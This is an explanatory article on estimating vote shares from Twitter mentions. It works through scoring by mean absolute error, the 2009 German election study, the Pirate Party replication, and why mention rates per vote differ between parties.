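# Estimating votes from tweets: why counting mentions fails and what sentiment weighting adds

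## How a vote estimate is made from tweets and how it is scored

Twitter is a social media service on which users publish short messages, called tweets, that anyone can read by default. It opened in 2006, and its owner renamed it X in July 2023. In the early 2010s a tweet could hold at most 140 characters. From 2010, researchers tried to estimate election results by counting the tweets that named each party. This method gives a percentage for each party, as an opinion poll does, but without asking anyone a question.

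The unit counted is the mention, a tweet that contains the name of a party or candidate, whatever it says about them. A tweet urging people to vote Labour counts as one mention of Labour, and so does a tweet blaming Labour for the state of the railways. Mentions therefore measure attention, and estimating votes from them assumes that votes are proportional to attention. *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010) found that the two were closely proportional in the 2009 German federal election, and most later work tried to replicate that finding or to explain why it would not replicate.

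### Why the idea appealed

Counting names to forecast votes began with newspapers. Before the first round of the 2007 French presidential election, the linguist Jean Véronis counted how often the major dailies named each candidate. Fernando Pereira (2007) reported that the candidates' relative numbers of mentions had come significantly closer to the result than the polls had. In *Predicting the 2011 Dutch Senate Election Results with Twitter*, Tjong Kim Sang and Bos (2012) considered this an easy case because only two candidates were standing. However, only the run-off had two candidates, and Véronis studied the first round, which had more.

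A better reason for caution is that the polls he beat were not especially good. French pollsters failed to foresee in 2002 that Jean-Marie Le Pen would reach the second round, and *Assessing the Accuracy of Polls for the French Presidential Election* concludes that by some measures they did no better in 2007. *Reading the Markets*, which Pereira wrote with Lerman, Gilder and others, tried to forecast the daily rises and falls of American candidates in 2004 on prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay out if a given candidate wins. It reports that raw counts of candidates' names "did very poorly". Press counts have still been a fairly good guide to final results. *Correlating Political Party Names in Tweets, Newspapers and Election Results* (Sanders and van den Bosch, 2022) compared mentions in newspapers and tweets over the ten days before each of five Dutch elections. Newspaper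 mentions were closer to the result in four of them, although there were about 2.2 million tweets and fewer than 60,000 articles.

In 2010 nobody had that comparison, and tweets looked like the better material. They were free to collect, they arrived within seconds, and by Tumasjan and colleagues' count, users posted more than a million an hour. Gayo-Avello (2013) notes in *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data* that other researchers had already matched web searches to flu outbreaks, unemployment and car sales. He also points out that those studies compared two series of numbers over a long period, while an election is a single event with a single set of results, a difference that the enthusiasm tended to hide. Researchers therefore have few chances to tell a good method from a lucky one.

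### Collecting and cleaning the tweets

Gayo-Avello's review describes four steps that fit every method in this literature. Researchers collect tweets, clean the collection, infer votes from what remains, and compare the inferred votes with the election result. Many of the disputes in the field are about choices researchers made at one of these steps, often without giving a reason.

Researchers collected tweets through Twitter's application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. The Search API reached back only a few days and favoured users whom Twitter's ranking treated as relevant. Most researchers therefore used the Streaming API, which delivered new tweets containing chosen keywords as users posted them. It did not supply past tweets, so anyone who had not started collecting before the campaign could not recover the missing weeks. The free version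 also delivered only a sample, and the complete stream, known as the Firehose, was expensive.

The accuracy of the estimate depends partly on whether that sample was fair. If it drops the same fraction of every party's tweets, the proportions between parties stay the same. If it drops a larger fraction of one party's tweets, the estimate shifts and the researcher has no way of noticing. In *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, Morstatter and Pfeffer (2013) complained that Twitter did not document which tweets it supplied or how many, and compared the sample with the Firehose to find out. *When is it Biased?* (2014) reports that the keyword stream is sometimes biased, while a separate channel, the Sample API, behaved like a true random sample of all tweets. However, the random sample yields fewer relevant tweets. If a set of keywords matches 10% of all tweets, filtering the random 1% sample for those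 keywords leaves 0.1% of all tweets, whereas the Streaming API supplies 1%, which is ten times as many but possibly biased.

In the Dutch study, Tjong Kim Sang and Bos collected tweets from the stream that contained any of about a hundred common Dutch words or a dozen Dutch hashtags (subject tags that users add to their tweets). To measure how much they missed, they separately gathered a month of tweets from 1,017 randomly chosen users who wrote mostly in Dutch, and found that the stream had caught about 37% of those tweets. Of the 1.7 million tweets they held for one Wednesday in February 2011, about 7,000 named a political party. They had hoped to estimate results for each province, but keeping only tweets with a known location would have left about 70 a day for all twelve provinces.

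A keyword list can miss tweets about a party and catch tweets about something else. The Dutch party ChristenUnie goes by CU, which Dutch users also write for "see you", and 11% of the tweets containing CU were goodbyes. Gayo-Avello found that most authors published very little about the keywords they had used. Collection periods ranged from one week before the vote to more than three years.

Researchers can no longer collect tweets in these ways because X withdrew its free research API for academics in 2023 (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). Some access may return in Europe. In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan for giving researchers access to data under the Digital Services Act and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

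Cleaning means removing or reweighting tweets so that the collection looks more like an electorate. A researcher may try to keep only likely voters, remove spam, automated accounts and organised propaganda, or give more weight to groups who vote but seldom tweet. The studies that Gayo-Avello reviewed did little of this. Two restricted their tweets by location, two attempted some correction for who tweets, and none removed spam. Language sometimes helped to identify location, since a tweet in Dutch about a Dutch party probably comes from the Netherlands, but it does not help with an American election. Researchers who skipped cleaning argued that errors cancel out in a large enough collection. Gayo-Avello objects that nobody had demonstrated this, and that attempts to repeat the successful studies usually did worse than the originals.

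### From mentions to shares

The simplest way to infer votes is to treat each mention as a vote. If n_i is the number of tweets that name party i, then

mention share of party i = n_i / Σ n_j

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the parties counted. Other methods first ask whether each tweet is for or against the party and adjust n_i accordingly, but they usually end with the same division.

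In an invented election with three parties, a researcher finds 4,500 tweets naming party A, 3,600 naming B and 900 naming C, for a total of 9,000 mentions. A tweet naming two parties counts once for each, so there may be fewer than 9,000 tweets. Dividing each party's count by the total gives its estimated vote share, shown here beside the votes.

| Party | Mentions | Mention share | Vote share | Gap in points |
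|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 | 50% | 44% | 6 |
| B | 3,600 | 40% | 46% | 6 |
| C | 900 | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The estimate depends on which parties the researcher includes in the total. If the researcher adds a fourth party, D, with 1,000 mentions, the total rises to 10,000 and A's share falls from 50% to 45%, even though the number of mentions of A hasn't changed.

### Scoring the estimate

The usual score is the mean absolute error, or MAE, the average gap between estimated and actual vote shares in percentage points. For k parties,

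MAE = (1/k) Σ |estimate_i − vote_i|

In the example that is (6 + 6 + 0) / 3 = 4 points. The vertical bars remove the sign from each gap. Without them the average would always be zero, because both columns add up to 100% and any overestimate for one party is balanced by underestimates for others. Some authors don't divide by k. Sanders and van den Bosch report the sum of the gaps, which would be 12 for the invented election, so readers have to check which figure a paper uses before comparing it with another.

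Comparing MAEs between elections is risky even when the formula is the same. If C's 10% had gone instead to five small parties with 2% each, and the tweets had predicted all five exactly, the gaps for A and B would still total 12 points. But that total would be divided by seven parties instead of three, and the MAE would drop from 4 to 1.7. Small parties almost always have small gaps, so including many of them lowers the MAE of any method. Gayo-Avello accepts MAE for comparing a method with the polls in one election but wants a better measure for comparisons across several. One of his suggestions is the root mean squared error, which squares the gaps before averaging them, so one large gap counts more than several small ones with the same total.

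Another test is whether the estimate picked the winner. An estimate can pass this test with a larger error than one that fails it. In the invented election, the tweets put A first but the voters chose B. An estimate of 30% for A, 62% for B and 8% for C would have named the right winner, but its MAE would have been 10.7, more than twice that of the tweet estimate. The difference was larger in the 2010 US Senate races. Tweet counts picked the winner in Kentucky with an MAE of 39.6 points, giving the winner about forty points more than the voters did. In California, an estimate that took the wording of tweets into account had an MAE of 6.3 but picked the loser.

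The verdict on an estimate can also depend on whether it is scored nationally or by state. Gayo-Avello's own estimate for the 2008 American presidential election correctly had Barack Obama winning, but it also had him winning Texas, which was badly wrong.

An estimate can also be scored by seats, which are often what people care about in parliamentary systems. The seat offset is the absolute difference in seats between an estimate and a poll or result, added up over all parties. If the invented parliament has 50 seats and allocates them in exact proportion, the tweets give A 25, B 20 and C 5, while the votes give 22, 23 and 5. The offset is 3 + 3 + 0 = 6. Each misplaced seat counts twice, once for the party that wrongly gains it and once for the party that wrongly loses it, so an offset of 6 means three misplaced seats.

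Tjong Kim Sang and Bos scored their work this way because Dutch pollsters published their forecasts in seats. Seats do not follow votes exactly, because seat numbers are rounded down and a rule that favours larger parties distributes the leftover seats. Dutch Senate seats depend on votes even less directly, since voters elect provincial representatives, who choose the senators three months later. In 2011 a voting incident at that second stage moved one seat from the party D66 to the Socialist Party, so even a forecast based on every citizen's vote would have been off by two seats, one for each party.

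These scores mean little without a baseline, a simple forecast that a method should beat before anyone takes it seriously. An MAE of 4 points could be impressive in an election that overturned a party system and useless in one where few voters changed their minds. For vote shares, Gayo-Avello proposes repeating the previous election's result. Suppose the invented parties had won 47%, 42% and 11% last time. Repeating those figures gives gaps of 3, 4 and 1 points and an MAE of 2.7, which is lower than the error of the estimate from 9,000 mentions. This baseline fails for new parties and for alliances that have formed or dissolved since, but it needs no new data and is hard to dispute. For picking winners in American races, the equivalent is to predict that the incumbent will win, which is right about nine times in ten. A method that calls half of its two-candidate races correctly falls far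 short of that and does no better than a coin toss.

A method may beat its baseline because researchers made the estimate after the election. In every study in Gayo-Avello's review, they computed the "prediction" once the result was known. They may have chosen the keywords, parties and dates in good faith, but they could already look up the result. Forecasters who work with polls and economic data publish before the vote, and the earlier the better.

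## Counting party mentions: the German election of 2009

Germans elected a new parliament, the Bundestag, on 27 September 2009. Angela Merkel had governed for four years with a coalition of her Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU), and the Social Democrats (SPD). She wanted to replace the SPD with the liberal Free Democrats (FDP). The socialist Die Linke and the Greens held the remaining seats in parliament. Most polls gave Merkel's preferred coalition a slight majority, and it took office after the election.

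Tumasjan and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published their study of this campaign in 2010. According to *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015), which forecasts that year's British election, their study was the first published attempt to estimate a national election result from Twitter.

### Six parties, 38 days

Tumasjan and colleagues collected 104,003 tweets, posted from 13 August to 19 September, that named one of the six parties in parliament or one of their prominent politicians. They included the politicians covered by the polling institute Forschungsgruppe Wahlen in its weekly popularity survey. About 70,000 of the tweets named a party, and the vote estimate used only party names. Among the examples they printed, a tweet telling anyone who wants civil rights to choose the FDP and one saying it was only a matter of time before the SPD dissolved both counted as mentions.

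| Party | Vote share | Mentions | Mention share | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 29.0% | 30,886 | 30.1% | 1.0 |
| SPD | 24.5% | 27,356 | 26.6% | 2.2 |
| FDP | 15.5% | 17,737 | 17.3% | 1.7 |
| Die Linke | 12.7% | 12,689 | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| Greens | 11.4% | 8,250 | 8.0% | 3.3 |
| CSU | 6.9% | 5,748 | 5.6% | 1.3 |

The mentions add up to 102,666, well above the number of tweets that named a party, apparently because many tweets named more than one. The vote shares are based only on votes for these six parties, so they also add up to 100%. The gaps total 9.8 points, an average of 1.63 per party. The unrounded figures give 1.65, the MAE that made the paper famous.

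The parties rank in the same order by mentions as by votes. Counting mentions also identifies the next government, since Merkel's preferred coalition has a majority of both, with 53.0% of the mentions and 51.4% of the votes. The count was least accurate for the Greens, whose share of mentions was more than a quarter below their share of votes.

Polls published by six institutes during the same weeks had errors of 1.1 to 1.7 points, so the error from the tweets was within the polls' range but near the high end. Tumasjan and colleagues also compared their error with those of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a prediction market at the University of Iowa. On the eve of the vote, its prices had missed by an average of 1.37 points in American presidential elections and 2.12 points in elections elsewhere. This comparison is weak because the errors come from different elections with different numbers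 of parties.

### The analysis of emotion words

The forecast did not take the tone of the tweets into account, although the paper's subtitle, *What 140 Characters Reveal about Political Sentiment*, can suggest that it did. Tumasjan and colleagues studied tone separately with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that uses word lists to calculate what percentage of the words in a text belong to categories such as anger, certainty and money. They machine-translated the tweets into English, joined all the tweets about each politician into a single text, and scored that text on twelve categories.

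Positive words outnumbered negative ones for almost every politician. The exception was Horst Seehofer, the CSU's leader, who had spent much of the campaign attacking the FDP, the coalition partner that the CDU, his sister party, wanted. Tweets about Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the SPD's candidate for chancellor, contained more tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", than tweets about other politicians. The paper connected this with his mixed signals about whom he would govern with. These readings are plausible, but they are easy to find when one already knows how the campaign went. Because the tweets were joined together, the program also could not separate comments in favour of a politician from comments against him. Angry words in tweets about Seehofer could come from people who were angry with him or from people who shared his anger at the FDP.

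Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2011) wrote in *Election Forecasts With Twitter*, the journal version of the paper, that the number of mentions is "not a sentiment measure" and shows only how much attention a party gets.

The journal version also examines whether parties that sounded alike on Twitter had similar programmes. For each pair of parties, it compares the distance between their word profiles with the distance between their election manifestos, and it reports a close correspondence. Die Linke is far from the parties of the right on both measures. But the SPD and the FDP have the most similar word profiles of the ten pairs, and only two pairs have manifestos that are further apart.

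The study also examined coalitions by dividing the number of tweets that named two parties together by the number expected by chance. A value above 1 means that users named the pair together more often than expected. The CDU and CSU scored 1.25. The CDU scored 1.23 with the SPD, its partner in the outgoing government, and only 1.04 with the FDP, its partner in the next one. Joint mentions followed the existing coalition more closely than the coming one, although the study presented them as a possible guide to upcoming ties.

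### Why the authors trusted the count

The study's own data were a reason for doubt. Of the 14,056 people who tweeted about the parties, 547 sent 44% of the tweets, and half sent just one each. Many users also concentrated on a single party, and accounts with "SPD" or "CDU" in their names devoted about 80% of their mentions to their own side. An earlier study of a political message board in British Columbia had found a similar concentration, and the party that won an absolute majority there had received only 27.2% of the mentions.

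Tumasjan and colleagues responded by comparing Twitter to a financial market. Traders are not a representative sample, and many are biased, yet market prices often predict well because they combine what many people know. They suggested that followers and retweets (tweets that users forward to their own followers) serve the same function on Twitter as prices do in markets, because users follow accounts that prove reliable and pass on information that seems valuable, and individual biases can cancel out. They wrote that they strongly believed the result was not due to chance.

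The analogy is weak because the estimate hardly uses these supposed prices. A tweet from an account with ten followers counts as much as a tweet from one with ten thousand. Retweets, which made up 19% of the tweets, do raise a party's count, but a retweeted joke adds as much as a retweeted valuable message. The authors cited two other successes with candidates' names. In a Japanese election, the most mentioned candidate had won in over 80% of constituencies, and a British website had come within an average of 1.75 points in 2010. These examples make pure luck less likely, but few people were publishing failures at the time.

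### The same count with other tweets

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011) published the first detailed reply, *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*. They had collected tweets themselves during the campaign, keeping every message from any user who had at least once written a party's name or a political keyword such as the German word for "election". For the same six parties and the same 38 days, they counted 178,825 mentions, 74% more than Tumasjan and colleagues. They could not explain the difference because Tumasjan and colleagues had not described how they obtained their tweets.

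Despite the difference in volume, the second count came even closer to the election result, with an MAE of 1.51. Jungherr and colleagues inferred that the two collections were similar enough for their further tests to apply to the original data too. On this point the replication supports Tumasjan and colleagues, since both collections closely matched the result.

The two counts agree less well on individual parties. The Greens' share of mentions was 8.0% in the original, below their vote share, and 14.2% in the replication, above it. The SPD's share fell from 26.6% to 22.6%, with its vote share of 24.5% roughly in the middle. Averaged over the six parties, the two sets of mention shares differ by 2.18 points, which is more than either differs from the election result. Two counts of the same parties over the same days can therefore have almost the same MAE and still disagree about whether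 Twitter over-represented the Greens.

### Changing the dates

The original period began on a Thursday of no particular importance in the campaign and ended on a Saturday eight days before the vote. Tumasjan and colleagues gave no reason for either date. A real forecast has to stop before the election, but Gayo-Avello found that all the other studies in his review had collected tweets until the election. Jungherr and colleagues tested whether the dates mattered by repeating the six-party calculation for other periods.

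| Days counted in the second collection | MAE in points |
|---|---|
| 13 August to 19 September | 1.51 |
| 20 August to 19 September | 1.62 |
| 27 August to 19 September | 1.82 |
| 3 to 19 September | 1.90 |
| 10 to 19 September | 2.17 |
| 17 to 19 September | 3.34 |
| 13 August to 27 September | 2.13 |

Every later starting date made the estimate worse. With only the last three days of the original period, the error more than doubled, and the Greens' share was off by 6.5 points. The mix of parties that people were tweeting about must have changed, because the smaller number of tweets does not explain this. At the average daily rate, three days would bring in about 14,000 mentions, and if the tweets were independent, random variation in a sample that size would typically move a party's share by less than half a point.

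Extending the period to election day raised the error from 1.51 to 2.13. The eight added days must therefore have had an error above 2.13 on their own, because days with a smaller error could not have raised the overall figure that far. Tweets matched the votes less closely in these last days, when one might expect the closest match. Some tweets from election day may have been reactions to the result, which would be another reason to stop collecting earlier.

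The choice of dates affects the error, but every period in the table beats a simple baseline. Gayo-Avello calculated that repeating the result of the previous German election would have given an MAE of 3.75 points. That baseline was weak in 2009 because the SPD fell from 34% to 23% of the vote, but tweets picked up much of that change. The tweet estimate for the whole campaign had an MAE of 2.13 points, which was worse than the forecasts of all six polling institutes.

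### Adding the Pirate Party

The choice of parties mattered far more. Tumasjan and colleagues had left out the Pirate Party, which was not in parliament. The party campaigned on internet policy, and its supporters did much of their campaigning online. Jungherr and colleagues added it and recalculated the shares for all seven parties.

| Party | Mention share | Vote share | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
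| CDU | 18.6% | 28.4% | 9.8 |
| CSU | 3.0% | 6.8% | 3.8 |
| SPD | 14.7% | 24.0% | 9.3 |
| FDP | 11.2% | 15.2% | 4.0 |
| Die Linke | 8.3% | 12.4% | 4.1 |
| Greens | 9.3% | 11.1% | 1.8 |
| Pirate Party | 34.8% | 2.1% | 32.7 |

The calculation is

MAE = (9.8 + 3.8 + 9.3 + 4.0 + 4.1 + 1.8 + 32.7) / 7 = 65.5 / 7 ≈ 9.4 points

This is about six times the error for six parties. Including the Pirates adds roughly 95,000 mentions to the total, so the CDU's share drops from 28.6% to 18.6%, although its count is still 51,165. The six established parties' shares of mentions are now all below their vote shares, by 32.8 points in total, which equals the Pirates' excess apart from rounding. On this count, the Pirate Party would have been the largest party in the Bundestag and would probably have supplied the chancellor. Jungherr and colleagues took their title from this result.

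They expected Tumasjan and colleagues to reply that everybody knew the Pirates would not enter parliament, and answered by asking how everybody knew. Much of that knowledge probably came from opinion polls, and anyone who relies on it is treating the polls as accurate enough to decide which parties to count. The tweet count then depends on polls, so it is no longer an independent method of prediction and can hardly be the complement to polls that Tumasjan and colleagues had proposed.

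Part of this criticism is too harsh. Jungherr and colleagues complained that the 2010 paper stated no rule for choosing parties, but it does describe its six as the parties represented in parliament. All six had held seats since 2005, so a researcher could have drawn up the same list in August 2009 without looking at polls. However, the paper never explains why this rule made sense for a method meant to measure public opinion from tweets. The rule also relies on the previous election, so it excludes every new party. The problem that Jungherr and colleagues identified therefore remains even if the polls played no part. A researcher cannot tell from the counts alone that the Pirates' 34.8% is wrong by a factor of sixteen while Die Linke's 8.3% is roughly right.

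According to Gayo-Avello, everyone who had repeated the count by 2012 left out minor parties, and only Jungherr and colleagues had studied how that choice affected the result.

### The authors' answer

Tumasjan and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2012). They maintained that the data supported the conclusions of their 2010 paper well.

In *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, a survey of the field, Gayo-Avello (2012) found their arguments unconvincing and thought that they had toned down their claims. They now said that Twitter data should complement polls, not replace them, and that the forecast had not been the main finding of their original paper. He noted that the paper's title prominently includes the phrase "predicting elections with Twitter".

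The 2010 paper had already said that Twitter "may complement traditional methods of political forecasting" and never proposed abolishing polls, so the first of these points was not really a retreat. The second point is also partly fair, because forecasting was the last of the paper's three research questions, after whether people used Twitter for political discussion and how well tweets reflected political opinion. But the paper also called Twitter a valid real-time indicator of political sentiment, and the journal version repeated this with "voters' political preferences" in place of "political sentiment". That is a claim about measuring support, and the Pirate Party example counts against it as much as against a forecast.

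The more modest claim, that tweets can complement polls, is easier to defend, because using polls to choose the parties is then not a problem. But tweets must still offer something that polls lack. The journal version lists speed, low cost and the possibility of sampling opinion at almost any moment. The last of these is hard to reconcile with the table of dates, in which shorter and more recent samples gave worse estimates.

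### The rule for choosing parties in 2013

Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2016), in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, tested the method on the next federal election, in September 2013. They obtained tweets from 1 July to election day from Gnip, a company that sold Twitter data, and counted mentions of eight parties: the six in parliament, the Pirates, and Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a new party that opposed the euro. The MAE was 7.36 points when they counted party names as keywords and 9.68 when they counted only hashtags. Predicting a repeat of the 2009 result would have given 3.58, and the polls had an error of 1.07. The error of the tweet counts varied widely from day to day, and the researchers concluded that choosing other dates would not have made the forecast accurate.

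The Pirates and the AfD were only part of the cause. The FDP won 4.8% of the vote and lost all its seats, yet it received 16.6% of the keyword mentions, slightly more than the CDU, which won 34.1% of the vote. The 2009 rule would have kept the FDP in the count because it was in parliament at the time. If the Pirates and the AfD are removed from the published counts and both sets of shares are recalculated for the remaining six parties, the MAE is still about 7.7 points, compared with 1.65 for the same six parties four years earlier.

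## Why a party's share of mentions differs from its share of votes

Counting mentions gave an average error of under two points in Germany in 2009 and over seven in 2013. A short formula shows what must be true of an election for the count to work. Suppose that party i wins a share v_i of all V votes, and that users post r_i mentions of it for every vote it receives. The party then has V × v_i × r_i mentions. Dividing by the total for all parties cancels V and leaves

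mention share of party i = v_i r_i / Σ v_j r_j

The sum in the denominator is the average number of mentions per vote across all voters. A party's mention share is its vote share times r_i, divided by that average, so the two shares match for every party only if r_i is the same for all of them. The total number of tweets hardly matters. One tweet for every thousand voters would give the right shares, apart from random variation, if every party attracted tweets at that rate.

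The formula is an identity, true in every election because r_i is defined as mentions divided by votes. It therefore cannot forecast a result, because nobody knows r_i until the votes are counted. It is useful because it replaces the vague question of whether Twitter reflects public opinion with the narrower one of why some parties attract more tweets per vote than others.

### Mentions per vote in Germany

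Dividing a party's mention share by its vote share gives its mentions per vote relative to the average. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal. The table gives this ratio for the 2009 counts by Jungherr and colleagues, with and without the Pirate Party. The last column repeats the gap between mention share and vote share for the six-party count.

| Party | Ratio, seven parties | Ratio, six parties | Gap in points, six parties |
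|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| CSU | 0.44 | 0.68 | 2.2 |
| SPD | 0.61 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| FDP | 0.74 | 1.11 | 1.7 |
| Die Linke | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Greens | 0.84 | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| Pirate Party | 16.6 | | |

Even among the six established parties, the Greens attracted nearly twice as many mentions per vote as the CSU. The error stayed small because the gap for each party, in percentage points, is its vote share multiplied by the proportion by which its share of mentions is too high or too low. The CSU's share of mentions was about a third too low, but the party won only 6.9% of the vote, so the gap was 2.2 points. The CDU and SPD, which together won more than half the vote, were both within 8% of the average number of mentions per vote.

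The Pirates attracted about 25 times as many mentions per vote as the CDU. Although they had only 2.1% of the votes, including them raises the average number of mentions per vote by half, which lowers every other party's ratio of mention share to vote share by a third. The other six parties' ratios stay in the same proportion to one another. The six-party count succeeded because those parties happened to have similar numbers of mentions per vote, which the method did not ensure.

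Each party's mentions per vote in one election could be used to correct later counts if the rate stayed stable. The 2013 figures from Jungherr and colleagues' study of that year's German campaign provide a test. The next table sets the CDU's mentions per vote at 1 in each year so that the elections can be compared.

| Party | 2009 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| CDU | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CSU | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| SPD | 0.9 | 1.4 |
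| FDP | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Die Linke | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Greens | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Pirate Party | 25.3 | 13.5 |
| AfD | | 4.6 |

Dividing the 2013 counts by the 2009 rates of mentions per vote would have cut the Pirates to a sensible 0.7%. It would also have given the FDP 19%, more than three times its real share, and it could not have produced an estimate for the AfD, which did not exist in 2009. Differences in how researchers collected tweets may explain some of the change in rates between the two years, but they are unlikely to explain why the FDP's rate rose more than sixfold.

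### Tweets against a party

Some mentions of a party come from its opponents. These hostile mentions distort the estimate when they make up a larger fraction of some parties' mentions than of others'. If the fraction were the same for every party, it would cancel when the researcher divided each party's count by the total.

German users marked tweets as for or against a party by adding a plus or minus sign to its hashtag, so #cdu+ supported the CDU and #cdu- opposed it. This made it possible to count supportive and critical mentions separately. *Tweets and votes, a special relationship* (Jungherr, 2013) examined how tweets about parties related to votes in the 2009 election, and Jungherr and his colleagues later counted the signed hashtags of the 2013 campaign.

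| Party | For | Against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 3,133 | 13,143 | 81% |
| CSU | 748 | 6,428 | 90% |
| SPD | 2,793 | 7,528 | 73% |
| FDP | 2,220 | 10,064 | 82% |
| Greens | 688 | 5,076 | 88% |
| Die Linke | 4,033 | 740 | 16% |
| AfD | 24,845 | 24,929 | 50% |
| Pirate Party | 23,154 | 2,261 | 9% |

The Pirates, the FDP and the AfD were all heavily over-represented in tweets in 2013, but for different reasons. Tweets about the Pirates came mostly from people who liked the party, tweets about the FDP came mostly from people who did not like it, and the AfD's supporters and opponents were equally active. A researcher could not see these differences from the three totals alone.

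Tweets with a plus or minus sign after the party hashtag are not a fair sample of all tweets. Most tweets with party hashtags carried no sign, and Jungherr and colleagues warn that supporters of the Pirates and the AfD, which used Twitter heavily in their campaigns, may have been keener to add one. Hostile mentions also explain only part of the gap between mentions and votes. When only favourable hashtags are counted, the Pirates and the AfD receive 78% of them, though together they won less than 7% of the vote.

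In the 2009 data, a party's mention count included tweets by its opponents. Tumasjan and colleagues identified 82 accounts with "SPD" in their names and 57 with "CDU". About a quarter of the messages from the SPD accounts named the CDU, and each of them added to the CDU's count. In those messages, 1.4% of the words were negative, compared with 0.5% in the same accounts' messages about the SPD.

### A few people write most of the tweets

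Each voter gets one vote in an election, but a count of mentions includes every mention a user posts. In the 2009 data, the 84 most active people wrote 14,710 tweets, an average of 175 each in 38 days. That is more than twice the number written by the 7,064 people who tweeted once.

This makes the sample much smaller than it looks. Suppose that each user writes about only one party, which is roughly true of the accounts with party names. The tweets of one user then tell a researcher no more than a single tweet would, and if user u wrote n_u tweets, the number of independent tweets that would be equally informative is

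effective sample = (Σ n_u)² / Σ n_u²

If each user always mentioned the same party, the effective sample size would be the square of the total number of tweets divided by the sum of the squares of each user's tweet count. When everybody writes once, this equals the number of users. With the 2009 figures it is at most about 1,400, although there were 69,318 tweets, and the 84 busiest users account for three quarters of the denominator. For a party with 30% of the mentions, the typical random error then rises from under 0.2 points to about 1.2. The assumption is extreme, since many users mention several parties, but the true effective sample size must still be well below 69,318. This weakens the argument that errors cancel out in a large collection.

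A party's share of mentions also rises when its supporters tweet more often than other parties' supporters do. In 2013, 714 people used the pro-CDU hashtags about four times each, while 1,010 people used the pro-AfD hashtags about 25 times each. This made the AfD, a new party that won 4.7% of the vote, look more popular than any other.

Counting people instead of tweets would remove this effect. Jungherr and colleagues published the number of users who named each party in 2013. Dividing each number by the total for all eight parties lowers the Pirates' share from 14.0% to 10.8%, but raises the FDP's from 16.6% to 17.3% and leaves the CDU's at 16.1%. The MAE rises from 7.4 points to 7.7. A small group of very active users can badly distort a count, but in this election users as a whole were just as unrepresentative of the electorate.

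### Who the users are

In June 2009, Twitter had 1.8 million users in Germany, 71% of whom had visited the site only once, according to market research that Tumasjan and colleagues quote. The people who kept using it were unusual. Jürgens and Jungherr analysed about four million tweets by more than 33,000 users in the 2009 campaign and found that the Pirate Party movement was the most influential group. They also found that established online activists and bloggers held strong positions in the network, unlike the traditional mass media, politicians and parties. This audience suited a party that campaigned on internet policy. Bruns (2013), in *What Do Twitter Patterns around Elections Actually Tell Us?*, reports a talk in which Jungherr attributed the Pirates' prominence to the demographics of German Twitter at the time, not to wide interest in the party.

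Today's users are still not typical of American adults. In a survey of 5,511 adults between January and June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 18% used X, down from 23% in 2021. Use was 31% among people under 30 and 7% among those aged 65 or over, who vote at higher rates. It was also higher among men than women (23% against 14%), and among graduates than people who had not gone beyond high school (22% against 14%).

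The survey found almost no difference by party, however. X was used by 20% of Republicans and Republican leaners and 19% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. These figures don't show that tweets represent the two parties fairly, because they include users who only read, while an estimate from tweets depends on those who post.

Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, estimated the partisan balance of posts on Twitter/X. He used the American National Election Studies, large surveys conducted around each presidential election that record how people voted and how often they post. He weighted each respondent's vote by posting frequency, from 20 for several times a day to 0 for never. In 2020, Democrats led by about 45 points in the weighted vote. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of about 50 points, although the platform's users as a whole still leaned slightly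 Democratic. Many Democrats still visited but had largely stopped posting.

The scores are crude. They put the most active group's output at only ten times that of the least active people who post at all, while in the German data the busiest group wrote 175 times as much as those who tweeted once. Still, it is hard to attribute a swing this large to the scoring, because Törnberg scored both years the same way.

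A 45-point lead means that posts split about 72 to 28, while Joe Biden beat Donald Trump by 4.5 points in the 2020 popular vote. By the identity, Democratic voters produced about 2.4 times as many posts per vote as Republican voters. In 2024, when Trump won by 1.5 points, this ratio was slightly below 1. Correcting the 2024 posts with the 2020 ratio would have turned a near tie into a predicted Republican win of about 73 to 27. The calculation uses posts written by each party's voters rather than mentions of each party, so it only illustrates how far such a rate can change between two elections on one platform.

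A bias that is the same everywhere does less harm. For two parties, the identity gives

mentions of A / mentions of B = (votes for A / votes for B) × (r_A / r_B)

If r_A / r_B is similar in every state, the tweets will give the wrong vote shares in each state but still put the states in the right order. The same is true of counts of users. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) found that in the 2020 presidential election, the balance of left-leaning and right-leaning Twitter users in each state broadly followed the state's vote, with swing states in between. It also cautions that this does not make Twitter users a representative sample of the electorate. Knowing that Twitter users lean further left in one state than in another is therefore not enough to predict the winner in either state.

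The make-up of Twitter's users explains the gap between mentions and votes better for the Pirates than for the AfD. Bruns describes the AfD of 2013 as not particularly at home on the internet, though Jungherr and colleagues credit it with a strong online following. Half of the signed hashtags about the AfD were hostile, and people who reject a party do not tweet about it daily unless something brings it to their attention.

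### Attention and support

A pollster puts the same question to everyone in the sample, including people who had not thought about politics that week, whereas Twitter users decide when to post. In Törnberg's surveys, the people who post most are those with the warmest feelings for one party and the coldest for the other. Moderates and people with mixed feelings post least, so a count of mentions includes little from the voters who might still change their minds.

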